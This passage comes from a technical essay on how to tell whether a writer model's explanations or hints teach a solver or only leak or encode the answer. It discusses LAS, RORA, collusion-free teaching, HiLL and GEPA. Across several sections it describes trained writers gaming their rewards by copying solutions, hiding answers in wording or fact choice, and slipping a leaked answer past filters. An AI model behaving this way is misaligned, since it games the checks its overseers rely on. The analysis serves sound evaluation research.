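They applied it to Llama 3, which they prompted to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and select every word it had relied on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence, which determined which adjective that was. Its score was −2.78, while any explanation free of encoding gets at least −0.69. No one had rewarded Llama 3 for another model's success, so encoding in this sense can arise simply because an explanation is incomplete.

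Puli and colleagues leave free text to future work. One way to extend their definition of encoding to text would be to compare two readers of a prefix. One learns from a neutral source that the statements in it are true. The other also knows that the writer chose to make these statements, in these words. If the second reader can predict the answer better, the prefix encodes it, through either its wording or its selection of facts. Some ordinary teaching would also count as encoding, because a hint that mentions factoring suggests that factoring will work, even if it never says so. This definition separates what a text states from what a reader can infer from the writer's choices, and not all such inferences are cheating.

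### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Researchers who evaluate written explanations were already trying to correct for leaked answers in 2020. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. As the observer, they trained T5-Base, a fairly small language model, to predict the answers from the question, the explanation or both.

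For each item i, let x be the question, e the explanation and ŷ the answer that the explained model gave. The gain on that item is

gᵢ = [observer predicts ŷ from x and e] − [observer predicts ŷ from x alone]

where each bracket is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. An item counts as leaking if the observer can predict ŷ from e alone. The measure, LAS, is then

LAS = ½ × (average g over leaking items + average g over non-leaking items)

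Suppose there are 100 items, of which 80 leak. With explanations, the observer's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% on the leaking items and from 60% to 65% on the other 20. The raw gain is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29 points. LAS is (35 + 5)/2 = 20 points, because it weights the two groups equally regardless of size.

Hase and colleagues chose this form because they didn't regard a leak as a fault in itself. People who explain an answer usually mention it, and by the researchers' estimate, human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in one well-known collection and 97% in another. The researchers wanted to hold leakage fixed and see what else the explanation contributes. They also trained models to write explanations that help the observer, with a penalty for merely restating the answer, and this raised LAS in some settings.

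Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating Explanations* that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem. In the invented example, the leaking items still contribute 17.5 of the 20 points. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, the remaining one determines half the score, and LAS can be high for explanations that only state the answer.

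Reporting only the non-leaking group's result, 5 points in the example, would not fully fix this. On yes-or-no questions, an observer that learns nothing from an explanation still guesses right about half the time, so about half the harmless explanations count as leaking. The non-leaking group therefore contains disproportionately many explanations that point to the wrong answer. The leak test also leaves out the question, as RLAD's check does, so an explanation like "choose the second option" can pass as harmless.

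### Taking the explanation away at test time

Pruthi and colleagues avoid having to classify leaks at all. A student model learns to imitate another model from examples of its answers, some with explanations attached. The test consists of new inputs without explanations. An explanation method is worth

(accuracy of a student trained with explanations) − (accuracy of a student trained without them)

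where accuracy means agreement with the imitated model. Stating or encoding the answer should gain nothing here. During training the student already has the answer, and at test time it no longer has the explanation.

In the main experiment, the imitated model judged whether film reviews were positive, and each explanation highlighted a tenth of the words. The researchers included a deliberate code that highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. A reader who saw these highlights at test time could score perfectly. But a student that trained with them on 1,000 reviews and was tested without them agreed with the model 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a student that had no explanations. The code did harm because training pushed the student to attend to the highlighted words, which were irrelevant. Highlights taken from the model's own attention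 weights, which record how strongly it draws on each word, raised the student's agreement to 93.9%.

The code did help a small recurrent network trained on 4,000 reviews, which reached 77.4% with the code and 71.1% without explanations. But random highlights brought it to 75.8%, so most of this gain didn't depend on what the highlights marked. A control with random explanations is therefore worth having even in this design.

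Pruthi and colleagues note that an explanation could transmit all the weights of the imitated model, and the student would then match that model perfectly on new inputs. They prevent this by allowing only highlighted words and by using students of several different designs. The approach takes a lot of computation, since every score requires training students. It also rates a whole collection of explanations, so it can't show whether one particular prefix is a code.

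### RORA

Four years after LAS, *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different correction, a five-step procedure in which the evaluating model unlearns the leak and keeps the rest of the explanation.

1. Train a very small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Such a model can't follow an argument, so it picks up shortcuts. A standard attribution method then shows which words it relies on across the whole dataset, and these count as suspected leaks.
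2. Train another model to fill in the suspected words, and produce one version of each explanation for every possible answer. "The answer is True" gets a twin that reads "The answer is False". The question and the correct answer stay the same in all versions.
3. Train the evaluating model on all versions at once, with an added penalty that pushes it towards a rule that works equally well on each. The altered words no longer go with the correct answer, so it learns to ignore them.
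4. Train a baseline model that sees only the question.
5. On test questions with the original explanations, average log P(correct answer | question, explanation) under the evaluating model, minus log P(correct answer | question) under the baseline.

The result is a gain in log probability, but for a reader that has learned to disregard the suspected leaks.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. People had written down the relevant facts, such as that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The researchers compared these facts with the same facts plus the answer, with a sentence that only restated the question and answer as a statement, and with the answer alone. The rows use different scales, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

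| Measure | Facts | Facts plus answer | Question restated | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| The same gain without steps 1 to 3 | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only RORA gives similar scores to the facts with and without the answer, and it scores both well above the empty explanations. LAS fails as Pruthi and colleagues had predicted, and where it is defined, it scores the restated question above the facts. REV, which measures what an explanation adds to such a restatement, scores the bare answer highest. RORA's scores also correlated better with people's ratings of individual explanations (0.36, against 0.05 for REV), though 0.36 is still modest.

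All the leaks in this test were readable. RORA should also catch the code of four opening words, because the small model trains on the writer's own texts and would learn that "Consider" goes with C. RORA would be more likely to miss a code in the order of the sentences, or one that makes sense only together with the question. Training a writer to raise its RORA score would push it towards codes of this kind.

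The procedure also needs a short list of possible answers, which an open-ended maths problem doesn't have. The penalty in step 3 needs tuning, and very high settings drove the scores of both good and bad explanations towards zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is true.

### Collusion-free teaching

Learning theorists met the same problem much earlier, in a setting simple enough for proofs. A teacher wants a learner to identify one concept out of a known collection, and may show it only true examples. If the two can agree on anything beforehand, they can number the examples and the concepts and use the fifth example to mean the fifth concept. In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed a condition to exclude such arrangements. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, state it this way. Let T(C) be the set of examples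 that the teacher shows for concept C, and L(S) the concept that the learner names after seeing a set S. The pair is collusion-free if

L(S) = L(T(C)) for every S that contains T(C) and is consistent with C

According to *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022), a learner should not change its guess when further true examples support that guess even more strongly.

Suppose a learner has to tell a duck from a penguin, and it has agreed with its teacher that "it has feathers" means duck and "it lays eggs" means penguin. Both statements are true of both birds. Adding "it lays eggs" to the message for the duck keeps the message true but gives the learner both signals, so it can't tell which bird is meant. If the message had been "it can fly", the same addition would have made no difference.

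Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that a teacher has a learner that meets the condition exactly when no two concepts clash in this way, with both fitting all the examples used to teach either one. If two concepts clashed, the learner would have to name both after seeing their combined examples. If none clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits everything it has seen and whose teaching examples are all present, and it will never find more than one.

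The condition still permits some conventions, as one of their examples shows. The concepts are the sets {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, and the teacher identifies each by saying that its first number belongs to it. "1 belongs" fits both {1,2} and {4,1}, so its content narrows four possibilities to two, which is one bit. The learner gets the other bit from the agreement that the teacher would have used "4 belongs" for {4,1}. No two sets clash, so the condition holds, but half the information comes from the teacher's choice of what to say, which is encoding by the standard of Puli and colleagues.

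Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that collusion has no general definition. In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (October 2026), Khazaliya and Kuske still described the 1996 condition as the most commonly accepted one. It is not known in general whether a collusion-free teacher ever needs more examples than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard a collection of concepts is to learn from random examples. They studied this question for one family of concepts, defined on networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, and proved that two examples always suffice.

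### Adding true statements to a prefix

The condition suggests testing a prefix that raises the solver's score by adding further true statements about the problem and measuring the gain again. Some of the statements should come before the original text, which is enough to break a code that depends on the opening word. The statements may themselves help or distract the solver, so the test also needs a run with the additions alone and another with equally long additions from an unrelated source.

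The theorem also indicates which statements to add, because a clash appears when the learner sees the examples for two concepts together. For a question whose answer is C, an experimenter can tell the writer that the answer is B, have it write a second prefix, and add the true statements from that prefix to the original. If the original explained why C is right, its reasons still hold, but if it signalled C through a code, the solver now sees signals for both B and C. True statements selected to favour B may still make a good solver less sure of C, so prefixes written by people should go through the same procedure for comparison.

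The theory assumes that the teacher shows only a set of examples, without order or wording, and can't say anything false. Any prefix is a more complex message than this. Real text has many more places to hide a code, and checking them requires a different test.

### Rewording the prefix

In the rewording test, another model rewrites the prefix, keeping its meaning but changing its words, sentence structure and order. If the gain was due to the meaning, most of it should remain. The noise and the JPEG compression did something similar to the maps of Chu and colleagues, leaving the visible map almost unchanged but destroying the hidden photograph. That result concerns images, so it doesn't establish how fragile codes in text are.

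The rewriting model should receive the prefix but not the question, because with the question it might solve the problem and add its own help. Without the question, however, it may misstate a technical hint, and it can do little with a formula. Some loss of gain is therefore normal, and rewording hints written by people can show how much. If rewording lowers the gain from those hints from 0.40 to 0.36 (a tenth), but lowers the gain from the trained writer's prefixes from 0.55 to 0.22 (six tenths), then much of the writer's gain depended on exact wording. The prefixes may have contained a code, but the rewriter may instead have dropped a steering phrase or changed odd wording that suits this solver.

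The two tests catch different things. The table gives what one would expect from the way each route works.

| How the prefix carries the answer | After adding true statements | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word | Lost if a new sentence comes first | Lost |
| A marker word anywhere in the text | Lost if the additions contain the marker for another answer | Usually lost |
| Order of the sentences | Often lost | Lost if the rewriter reorders them |
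| Choice of which facts to mention | Lost if the additions include the facts that stand for other answers | Kept |
| Plain statement of the answer | Kept | Kept |
| A method that solves the problem | Kept | Kept |

The last two rows are the same, so neither test can distinguish a leak from insight. "The answer is 3" and the hint to subtract 1,788 both keep their meaning in any wording. Both tests are useful only alongside a filter for readable leaks or a test on new problems.

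The main weakness of rewording, shown in the row on the choice of facts, is that it keeps the facts that encode the answer. If an explanation mentions height to signal pneumonia and hair colour to signal a cold, a faithful rewrite will still mention the same fact.

Designers could also reword every prefix during training, before the solver reads it. The writer would then get no reward from codes that the rewording destroys, but training would still favour any that survive it. For instance, a writer that can choose among four correct and equally suitable worked examples can convey two bits through its choice, enough to give the answer to a four-option question.

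## Rewarding help that still counts when the hint is removed

A stated answer and a sound method both still help a solver after the hint is reworded, but only the method helps with the next problem. Pruthi and colleagues tested for this lasting benefit by taking the explanations away. Their test requires training a student for every score, so it can't easily serve as the reward for each new text. Qu and colleagues rewarded their writer model for the solver's accuracy while the solver could see the text. Two other groups also score the text while the solver can see it, but they add a penalty meant to predict whether the help will last, and they test the solver without the text only at the end.

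### Explanations the solver might have written itself

For a question x, its solution y and the writer's explanation e, Cetin and colleagues, who work at the Japanese company Sakana AI, compute the reward with the help of a small solver with fixed weights:

reward = S − 3K

S = average log probability of the tokens of y, once the solver has read x and e, + 0.01 × the lowest of these log probabilities

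K = average KL divergence over the tokens of e + 0.01 × the largest of these divergences

The KL divergence compares the writer's prediction of each token with that of the solver, which isn't given the solution, so K is high when the explanation takes steps to which the solver assigns low probability. If the writer puts "so the root must be 3" in its first sentence, the 3 raises K and lowers the writer's reward.

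The terms for the lowest and largest values stop a writer from hiding a leap in reasoning by making the explanation longer. One token with a divergence of 5 adds 0.05 to the average in a 100-token explanation, but only 0.005 in a 1,000-token one. The term for the largest value adds another 0.05 at either length.

After training, the writer explained about 17,000 maths and coding problems. New students, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to produce these explanations and the solutions when given only the questions. They then took three tests without the writer: AIME 2024, MATH 500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). For comparison, other students learned from edited reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, on the same problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

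| What the student trained on | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Explanations, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Explanations, reward without lowest and largest values | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Explanations, reward without K | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

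Without K, the writer learned to copy the solution into its explanation. For a problem about how many sheets of paper a double-sided document needs, the explanation repeated the reference solution, including the program. Copying keeps S high while the solver can see the text, but students trained on these texts did worse than the model they started from. On MATH 500 they solved 52 fewer of the 500 problems, a drop far too large to be due to chance. They had probably learned to write out a finished solution at once instead of working towards one.

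The lead over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is less certain. Each student answered each problem only once, and the difference is one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and about nine questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. But a student with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, rising from 53.2% to 73.2% with the small writer's explanations and to 71.5% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

Cetin and colleagues also tested whether the reward predicts how well a text teaches. Before reinforcement learning began, they had the writer produce 16 explanations for every question, ranked them by reward, and trained one student on each rank. Rank and student performance correlated at more than 0.89. This supports the reward as a measure of ordinary explanations, but it is weaker evidence about explanations from a writer trained to maximise the reward, because that training can favour text that scores well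 without teaching well.

In a further test, the students had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. The writer had never trained on this task, yet students that learned from its explanations did better than a model trained directly on the task with reinforcement learning, which scored 50.8%. However, a student trained only on general reasoning examples, which included none of these problems, already scored 49.2%. Cetin and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on the task mostly steered the model towards longer reasoning. Some of the gains in the table may have the same cause, since a student can apply a habit of reasoning at length to new problems as easily as it can apply an idea.

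### A ceiling on what the writer can earn

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers* arrived at its two terms by intuition. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives almost the same reward from probability theory, and the derivation shows what the penalty costs. Take a simplified version with equal weights on the two terms and with sums over tokens instead of averages. Let q(e|x,y) be the writer's distribution over explanations and P the solver's. Then

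average log P(y|x,e) − KL(q(e|x,y) ‖ P(e|x)) = log P(y|x) − KL(q(e|x,y) ‖ P(e|x,y))

The average is over the writer's explanations, and P(y|x) is the solver's chance of reaching the solution when it writes its own explanation first. The last term is never negative, so the writer's reward can't exceed log P(y|x), which is what the solver already achieves alone. The writer reaches this maximum by writing what the solver would have written when it succeeds.

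Suppose the solver succeeds 1% of the time, and a certain lemma would raise this to 90%. The solver can't be writing the lemma on its own more than about 1.1% of the time, or it would succeed more often than it does. A writer that always supplies the lemma therefore scores log 0.9 on one term and loses at least log 90 on the other, for a total of at most log 0.01, and the same limit applies to any other lemma.

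This ceiling does not apply to the real reward because it uses averages and a weight of 3. If the simplified reward is divided by the length of the solution, its weight on the average divergence becomes the length of the explanation divided by the length of the solution. For a copied solution this ratio is 1, so a weight of 3 is stricter than the theory requires. For an explanation ten times as long as the solution, the ratio is 10, so a weight of 3 is lenient. The practical reward thus penalises short copies heavily and long explanations less, whether the extra length comes from new ideas or padding. When Cetin and colleagues removed the terms for the lowest and largest values, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's, with many steps that only repeated earlier ones.

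### Training with hints, testing without them

The same question arises when trainers use hints in reinforcement learning. They add a hint to a problem that the solver always fails, reinforce the attempts that now succeed, and remove the hint at test time.

In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained solvers with four kinds of hint, then tested them without hints. Abstract cues about the knowledge needed worked best, followed by the first quarter of a worked solution, then an explanation of why the answer is right. The bare answer worked worst, even though the prompt included an instruction not to accept it blindly. The solver learned to repeat the answer it was given, which was no use once the hints were removed.

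The gain from good hints was modest. Across six benchmarks, a small Llama model averaged 35.9% after ordinary training, 37.5% with hints it had written itself, and 39.3% with hints from o4-mini.

In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) gave a model parts of the solution as hints. During a single training run, the training reward rose quickly while accuracy on MATH 500 without hints stayed flat, which they call an illusion of high rewards. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) addresses this problem by withdrawing hints step by step during training until the solver works without them.

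Trainers also have to decide whether to reinforce an attempt that succeeded with a hint as an answer to the question alone or to the question with the hint. Wang and colleagues use the question alone, and give less weight to updates that would be unstable. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, keep the hint in the input. When they left it out of the update, average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. But keeping the hint means the solver practises solving the question with it, and the trainers have to hope that the skill carries over to the question without it.

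### Hint reliance and its bound

Xia and colleagues tried to put a number on that hope. Their system, HiLL, trains a hint writer and a solver side by side. Whenever the solver fails all eight attempts at a question, the writer proposes four hints, and the solver makes eight new attempts with each. For a hint h and a written solution τ, they define hint reliance as

ρ(τ) = log P(τ|x,h) − log P(τ|x)

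and average it over the correct solutions that the solver writes with the hint. If the average is near zero, the solver could have written the same solutions without help. If it is large, they were unlikely without the hint.

Let p be the solver's success rate without the hint and p_h its success rate with it. Xia and colleagues prove that the average reliance ρ satisfies

ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL(correct solutions with the hint ‖ correct solutions without it)

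The proof takes only a few lines. The probability of writing a particular correct solution is the probability of being correct at all, times the probability of that solution among the correct ones. This holds with the hint and without it. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms splits ρ(τ) into log(p_h / p), which is the same for every correct solution, and a log ratio between the two distributions of correct solutions. Averaging that log ratio over the solutions written with the hint gives a KL divergence, by definition. Since a KL divergence is never negative, ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and rearranging gives the bound

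p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ)

The quadratic x² − 5x + 6 = 0 illustrates the identity. Suppose the solver succeeds 20% of the time without the hint, 15% by the quadratic formula and 5% by factoring, and treat each method as a single written solution. After reading "try factoring the left-hand side", it succeeds 60% of the time, 6% by the formula and 54% by factoring. The rise in success contributes log 3, or 1.10, and the shift between methods contributes 0.95, so the reliance is 2.05. The bound then guarantees an unaided success rate of at least 7.7%, well below the actual 20%.

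### The weighted reward and its results

HiLL's reward for a valid hint multiplies two factors:

R = [1 − p̂⁸ − (1 − p̂)⁸] × exp(−max(ρ̄, 0) / T)

Here p̂ is the share of the eight hinted attempts that succeed, ρ̄ is the reliance divided by each solution's length in tokens, and T is a constant set to 0.3. The first factor is the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which the solver needs in order to learn. It is 0.66 when one attempt in eight succeeds, peaks at 0.99 when half do, and drops to zero when all do. The second factor, the transfer weight, shrinks as reliance grows. A hint that gives away the answer or a key computation counts as invalid and receives −0.2.

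The table shows the solvers' average accuracy without hints, in percent. The row for training without hints comes from Liao and colleagues, who used the same 15,000 questions.

| Solver | Training | Six maths benchmarks | Two other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No hints | 21.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hints, no transfer weight | 23.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hints, transfer weight | 24.6 | 35.3 |
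| Qwen2.5-7B | No hints | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hints, no transfer weight | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hints, transfer weight | 44.2 | 51.0 |

Most of Llama's improvement in maths scores comes from having hints at all, and the weight adds 0.9 points. On Qwen the weight adds 1.5 points, about as much as the hints do. Each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a step without hints.

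These differences need some caution because the researchers tested each solver every 50 steps during 500 steps of training and reported the version with the best benchmark accuracy. Liao and colleagues did the same. Picking the best of ten versions this way raises every figure, especially for runs whose scores fluctuate, so a gap of 0.9 points could partly be luck. Still, the weight helped both solvers on both groups of benchmarks, and all three values of T that Xia and colleagues tried on Llama beat training without it. The weight therefore probably helps, though how much is uncertain.

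The solver's reliance on hints climbed steadily during training without the weight but stayed low with it. The weight also led to shorter hints with fewer mathematical expressions. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the writer had learned to suggest ideas instead of doing the work.

### What the penalty falls on

The bound offers limited reassurance because p is the solver's success rate on the same question before it has learned anything from the hint. Low reliance guarantees only that the solver could already succeed nearly as often without help, and does not predict what it will be able to do after training.

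A hint that lifts success from 1% to 50% has a reliance of at least log 50, or 3.9, whether it gives the solver an idea it lacked or states the answer. The writer can lower this part of the reliance only by helping less, or by helping with questions the solver could nearly do anyway. Like the ceiling on the simplified reward of Cetin and colleagues, the penalty falls on whatever is new to the solver.

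The other part, the KL divergence, can even make the leak score better than the advice. Suppose the solver reads "the answer is 3", still splits its attempts between factoring and the formula in the usual proportions, and always ends with 3. Its success rises from 20% to 100%, which contributes log 5, or about 1.61. The mix of correct solutions hasn't changed, so the KL divergence is zero and the reliance is 1.61, lower than the 2.05 for the advice to factor. The advice scores worse because it changed the solver's method, as advice is meant to do.

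HiLL's reward would still be zero for this leak, because the first factor is zero when all eight attempts succeed. But that factor is highest when a hint works half the time, so a leak vague enough for the solver to miss on some attempts can score well on it.

Dividing by length makes the penalty on the rise in success very small. Suppose a hint lifts success from 0.1% to 50%, and the correct solutions are 1,000 tokens long. The total penalty is log 500, or 6.2, which is 0.006 per token. If the mix of correct solutions stays the same, the transfer weight is exp(−0.006 / 0.3), or about 0.98, so the writer loses about 2% of its reward for a 500-fold increase in success. Some such division is hard to avoid, because with the same T and no division, the weight would be about one in a billion, and hints that made a real difference would receive almost no reward. But the bound depends on the total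 reliance, which can be large enough to make the bound worthless even when the average per token is low.

For long solutions, then, the transfer weight mostly measures how much the hint changes the wording of the solver's correct answers. Xia and colleagues noticed this sensitivity. Introducing the hint with "Here is a hint to help you:" raised reliance because the solver began its answers with phrases like "Given the hint", which it would rarely write otherwise, so they left the introduction out. This sensitivity may also explain why the hints became shorter. A hint that sets up coordinates leads the solver to copy the notation throughout its answer, and every copied symbol adds to the reliance, while a bare number at the end of an otherwise ordinary solution adds very little.

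### The trapezoid hint

Xia and colleagues illustrate the effect of the weight with the hints that each version of the writer gave for two questions. In the first question, a segment slides along a line, and the solver has to find the path of a moving intersection point. The writer trained with the weight suggests expressing the point in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. This strategy applies to many problems, which supports the researchers' account.

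The second question concerns a trapezoid ABCD with parallel sides AB = 33 and CD = 21, legs of 10 and 14, and acute angles at A and B. It asks for the length of the shorter diagonal. One can solve it by dropping perpendiculars from C and D to the long side. They cut off two end pieces, u and v, which together make up 33 − 21 = 12. Let u be the piece under the leg of 10 and h the height. Then

u² + h² = 100 and v² + h² = 196

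Subtracting gives v² − u² = 96. Since v + u = 12, v − u = 8, so u = 2, v = 10 and h² = 96. The shorter diagonal runs 2 + 21 = 23 units along the base, so its square is 23² + 96 = 625 and its length is 25.

The writer trained with the transfer weight produced a hint about a triangle with the numbers 14, 12 and 10, whose angle is supposed to give "a result just above 25". Xia and colleagues present this as conceptual guidance, but it gives the answer, 25, to within rounding. A solver with only a rough idea of the method could try 25 and be right. The hint is also false, because the answer is not above 25. It contains four specific numerical values, although the writer's instructions forbade them, and one of these, the 12, is an intermediate result that the question does not state.

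The writer trained without the weight told the solver to draw a line from D parallel to BC, which cuts off a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10. The law of cosines then gives the cosine of the angle at A as 5/7, and the hint then reuses that angle. Applying the law again to the triangle with sides 33 and 14 gives 33² + 14² − 2 × 33 × 14 × 5/7 = 625, so the third side is 25. This hint gives much of the solution, and a strict leak filter might reject it. But the parallel line turns any trapezoid with four known sides into a triangle with three known sides, so this hint is the more useful of the two for the next problem.

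The solver succeeded in half of its attempts with the longer hint and in about one in eight with the shorter one. A single success in eight attempts is weak evidence that the shorter hint helped at all. A solver that succeeds 10% of the time unaided has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts, still without a hint.

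For the transfer weight to put the shorter hint ahead, the longer hint would need a reliance at least 0.12 higher per token, because the first factor of the reward is 0.99 for the longer hint and 0.66 for the shorter one. Over 1,000 tokens that makes 124, twenty times the 6.2 that a rise from 0.1% to 50% adds. Only a large change in the wording of the solutions could produce such a difference, and how much the hint helps has little effect on it.

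A hint like this can get past the instructions and the leak check, do well under a measure designed to catch shortcuts, and look conceptual to the people who built the system. But it is one hint out of thousands, and the other example is sound, so we can't conclude from it that the trained writer usually leaks.

### The same problem and the next one

Retesting the solver on the same question without the hint doesn't settle whether it learned anything general, because it may remember the answer. HiLL trains for 500 steps on 128 questions at a time, drawn from a set of 15,000, so each question comes up about four times. A solver that once reached the answer 25 with the trapezoid hint may remember that number the next time. Its unaided success rate on that question would rise, and its reliance on any later hint would fall, without any progress in geometry. Liao and colleagues found that their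 solver needed fewer hints as training went on, and interpreted this as growing ability. Some of it may be memory, since they used the same 15,000 questions and number of steps as HiLL.

Suppose the solver is then given a different trapezoid, with parallel sides 25 and 11, legs of 13 and 15, and acute angles at the long side. Its shorter diagonal is 20. A solver that has learned to draw the parallel line gets a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 and can finish the problem, while having learned "just above 25" doesn't help. If the numbers were chosen so that the solver had never seen the problem, neither a leaked answer nor a code for it could help.

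Hint reliance can't capture this distinction, because it compares two probabilities that one solver assigns to solutions of one question. Xia and colleagues' scores on other benchmarks, measured without the hints, do capture it, so they are better evidence for the transfer weight than the bound is, despite how the team chose which versions to report. But those scores apply to a whole training run. A few hundred good hints can raise a solver's average while many others leak answers, so a trainer who wants to judge a particular hint needs a matching new problem for it.

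A solver can improve on new problems without gaining insight. It may have learned to work at greater length, as some of the student models trained by Cetin and colleagues probably did. A student that trains on another model's text can also learn test answers which that model had memorised, so the problems may not be new to it.

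## One prompt for every question, and how much it can carry

Biddulph suggests using one shared prompt for all questions, because a writer that finishes the prompt before anyone picks the test question can't put that question's answer in it.

A shared prompt rules out coded answers as well as plain leaks, because an opening word that stands for C doesn't help when every question comes with the same opening word. A prompt finished before the next question is statistically independent of that question and its answer, so any gain has to come from something that works across many questions. That could be insight, but it could also be a formatting instruction, a quirk of the solver, a flaw in the grader or a phrase that triggers recall of a leaked test.

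The argument applies only to questions that were not used in the search for the prompt. Searches try many prompts and keep those that score well, so they use up many questions.

### How GEPA searches

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the search method that Biddulph and Carroll later used. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, needs a set of training questions, which the writer may read along with their answers, and a set of validation questions, which it may not read. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the researchers used 150 training questions, 300 validation questions and 300 more for the final test.

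1. Start a pool with one simple prompt, and score the solver with it on every validation question.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the solver with it on three training questions.
3. Show the writer the prompt, the solver's reasoning and answers, the scores and any written feedback from the grader. The writer works out what went wrong and proposes a new version.
4. Run the solver with the new version on the same three questions, and discard the version if the score hasn't improved.
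5. Otherwise add it to the pool and score it on every validation question.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget of attempts runs out. GEPA then returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

The "Pareto" part is how GEPA chooses which prompt to revise in step 2. Suppose prompt A solves validation questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only question 4, and prompt C solves only question 2. C never does better than A, so GEPA drops it. A has the top score on three questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. A search that always revised the best prompt would never build on what B does right. With Qwen3 8B as the solver, GEPA's method of choosing raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

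### What the prompts gained

Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average test score from 45.2% to 54.9%, using between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task. Reinforcement learning on the model's weights, with 24,000 attempts per task, averaged 48.9% but beat GEPA on AIME 2025.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested the prompts that GEPA had found using only Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model. The table gives GPT-4.1 Mini's test scores in percent.

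| Task | Simple prompt | Prompts found with GPT-4.1 Mini | Prompts found with Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench maths | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
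| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

About three quarters of the average gain remained when the solver changed, so most of it can't be due to a quirk of one model. But HotpotQA alone accounts for just over half of the transferred gain, and steering may explain much of that. With the simple prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini scored lower on HotpotQA than the weaker Qwen3 8B (38.0% against 42.3%), which suggests it often gave the right answer in the wrong form. The optimized prompts require short answers, such as a nickname alone instead of a sentence containing it. On the two maths tests, where a format rule can help less, only a third of the gain transferred on one and a fifth on the other.

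Unlike the other tasks, IFBench tests kinds of instruction that don't occur in the training questions. GEPA also gained least on IFBench for both solvers, with 4.9 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 1.7 for Qwen3 8B.

### Training answers that stay in the prompt

The prompts that Agrawal and colleagues print in full contain many details from particular questions. GPT-4.1 Mini's prompt for answering HotpotQA questions includes three questions with their correct answers, among them what type of company Zipcar is (a car-sharing company) and who helped create the comic *Zombo* (Al Ewing). A prompt for Qwen3 8B includes the question of which of two American football players is younger, along with their birth dates. These items presumably come from the training set, the only questions the writer could read. The optimized prompt for PUPA, a privacy task, includes a person's name as an example of what to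 remove.

Two features of the method encourage this. The writer's instructions are to record all "niche and domain specific factual information", because the solver may not have it later. Step 4 then tests each new prompt on the same three questions whose answers the writer has just read, so a prompt that copies those answers passes easily. The safeguard is the validation set, where copied answers don't help. But they usually don't hurt there either, so they can stay in a prompt that scores well for other reasons. Biddulph and Carroll told their writer not to overfit to the examples.

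A rule can be just as specific to the training questions as a fact. GEPA's IFBench prompt for Qwen3 8B includes an instruction to begin every response by repeating the query word for word. Some training tasks probably required this, and the writer turned it into a general instruction. *TextReg* (2026) calls the broader problem "prompt distributional overfitting". As the search goes on, the prompt gets longer and collects narrow instructions. It may still do well on new questions from the same source but get worse on harder or slightly different ones.

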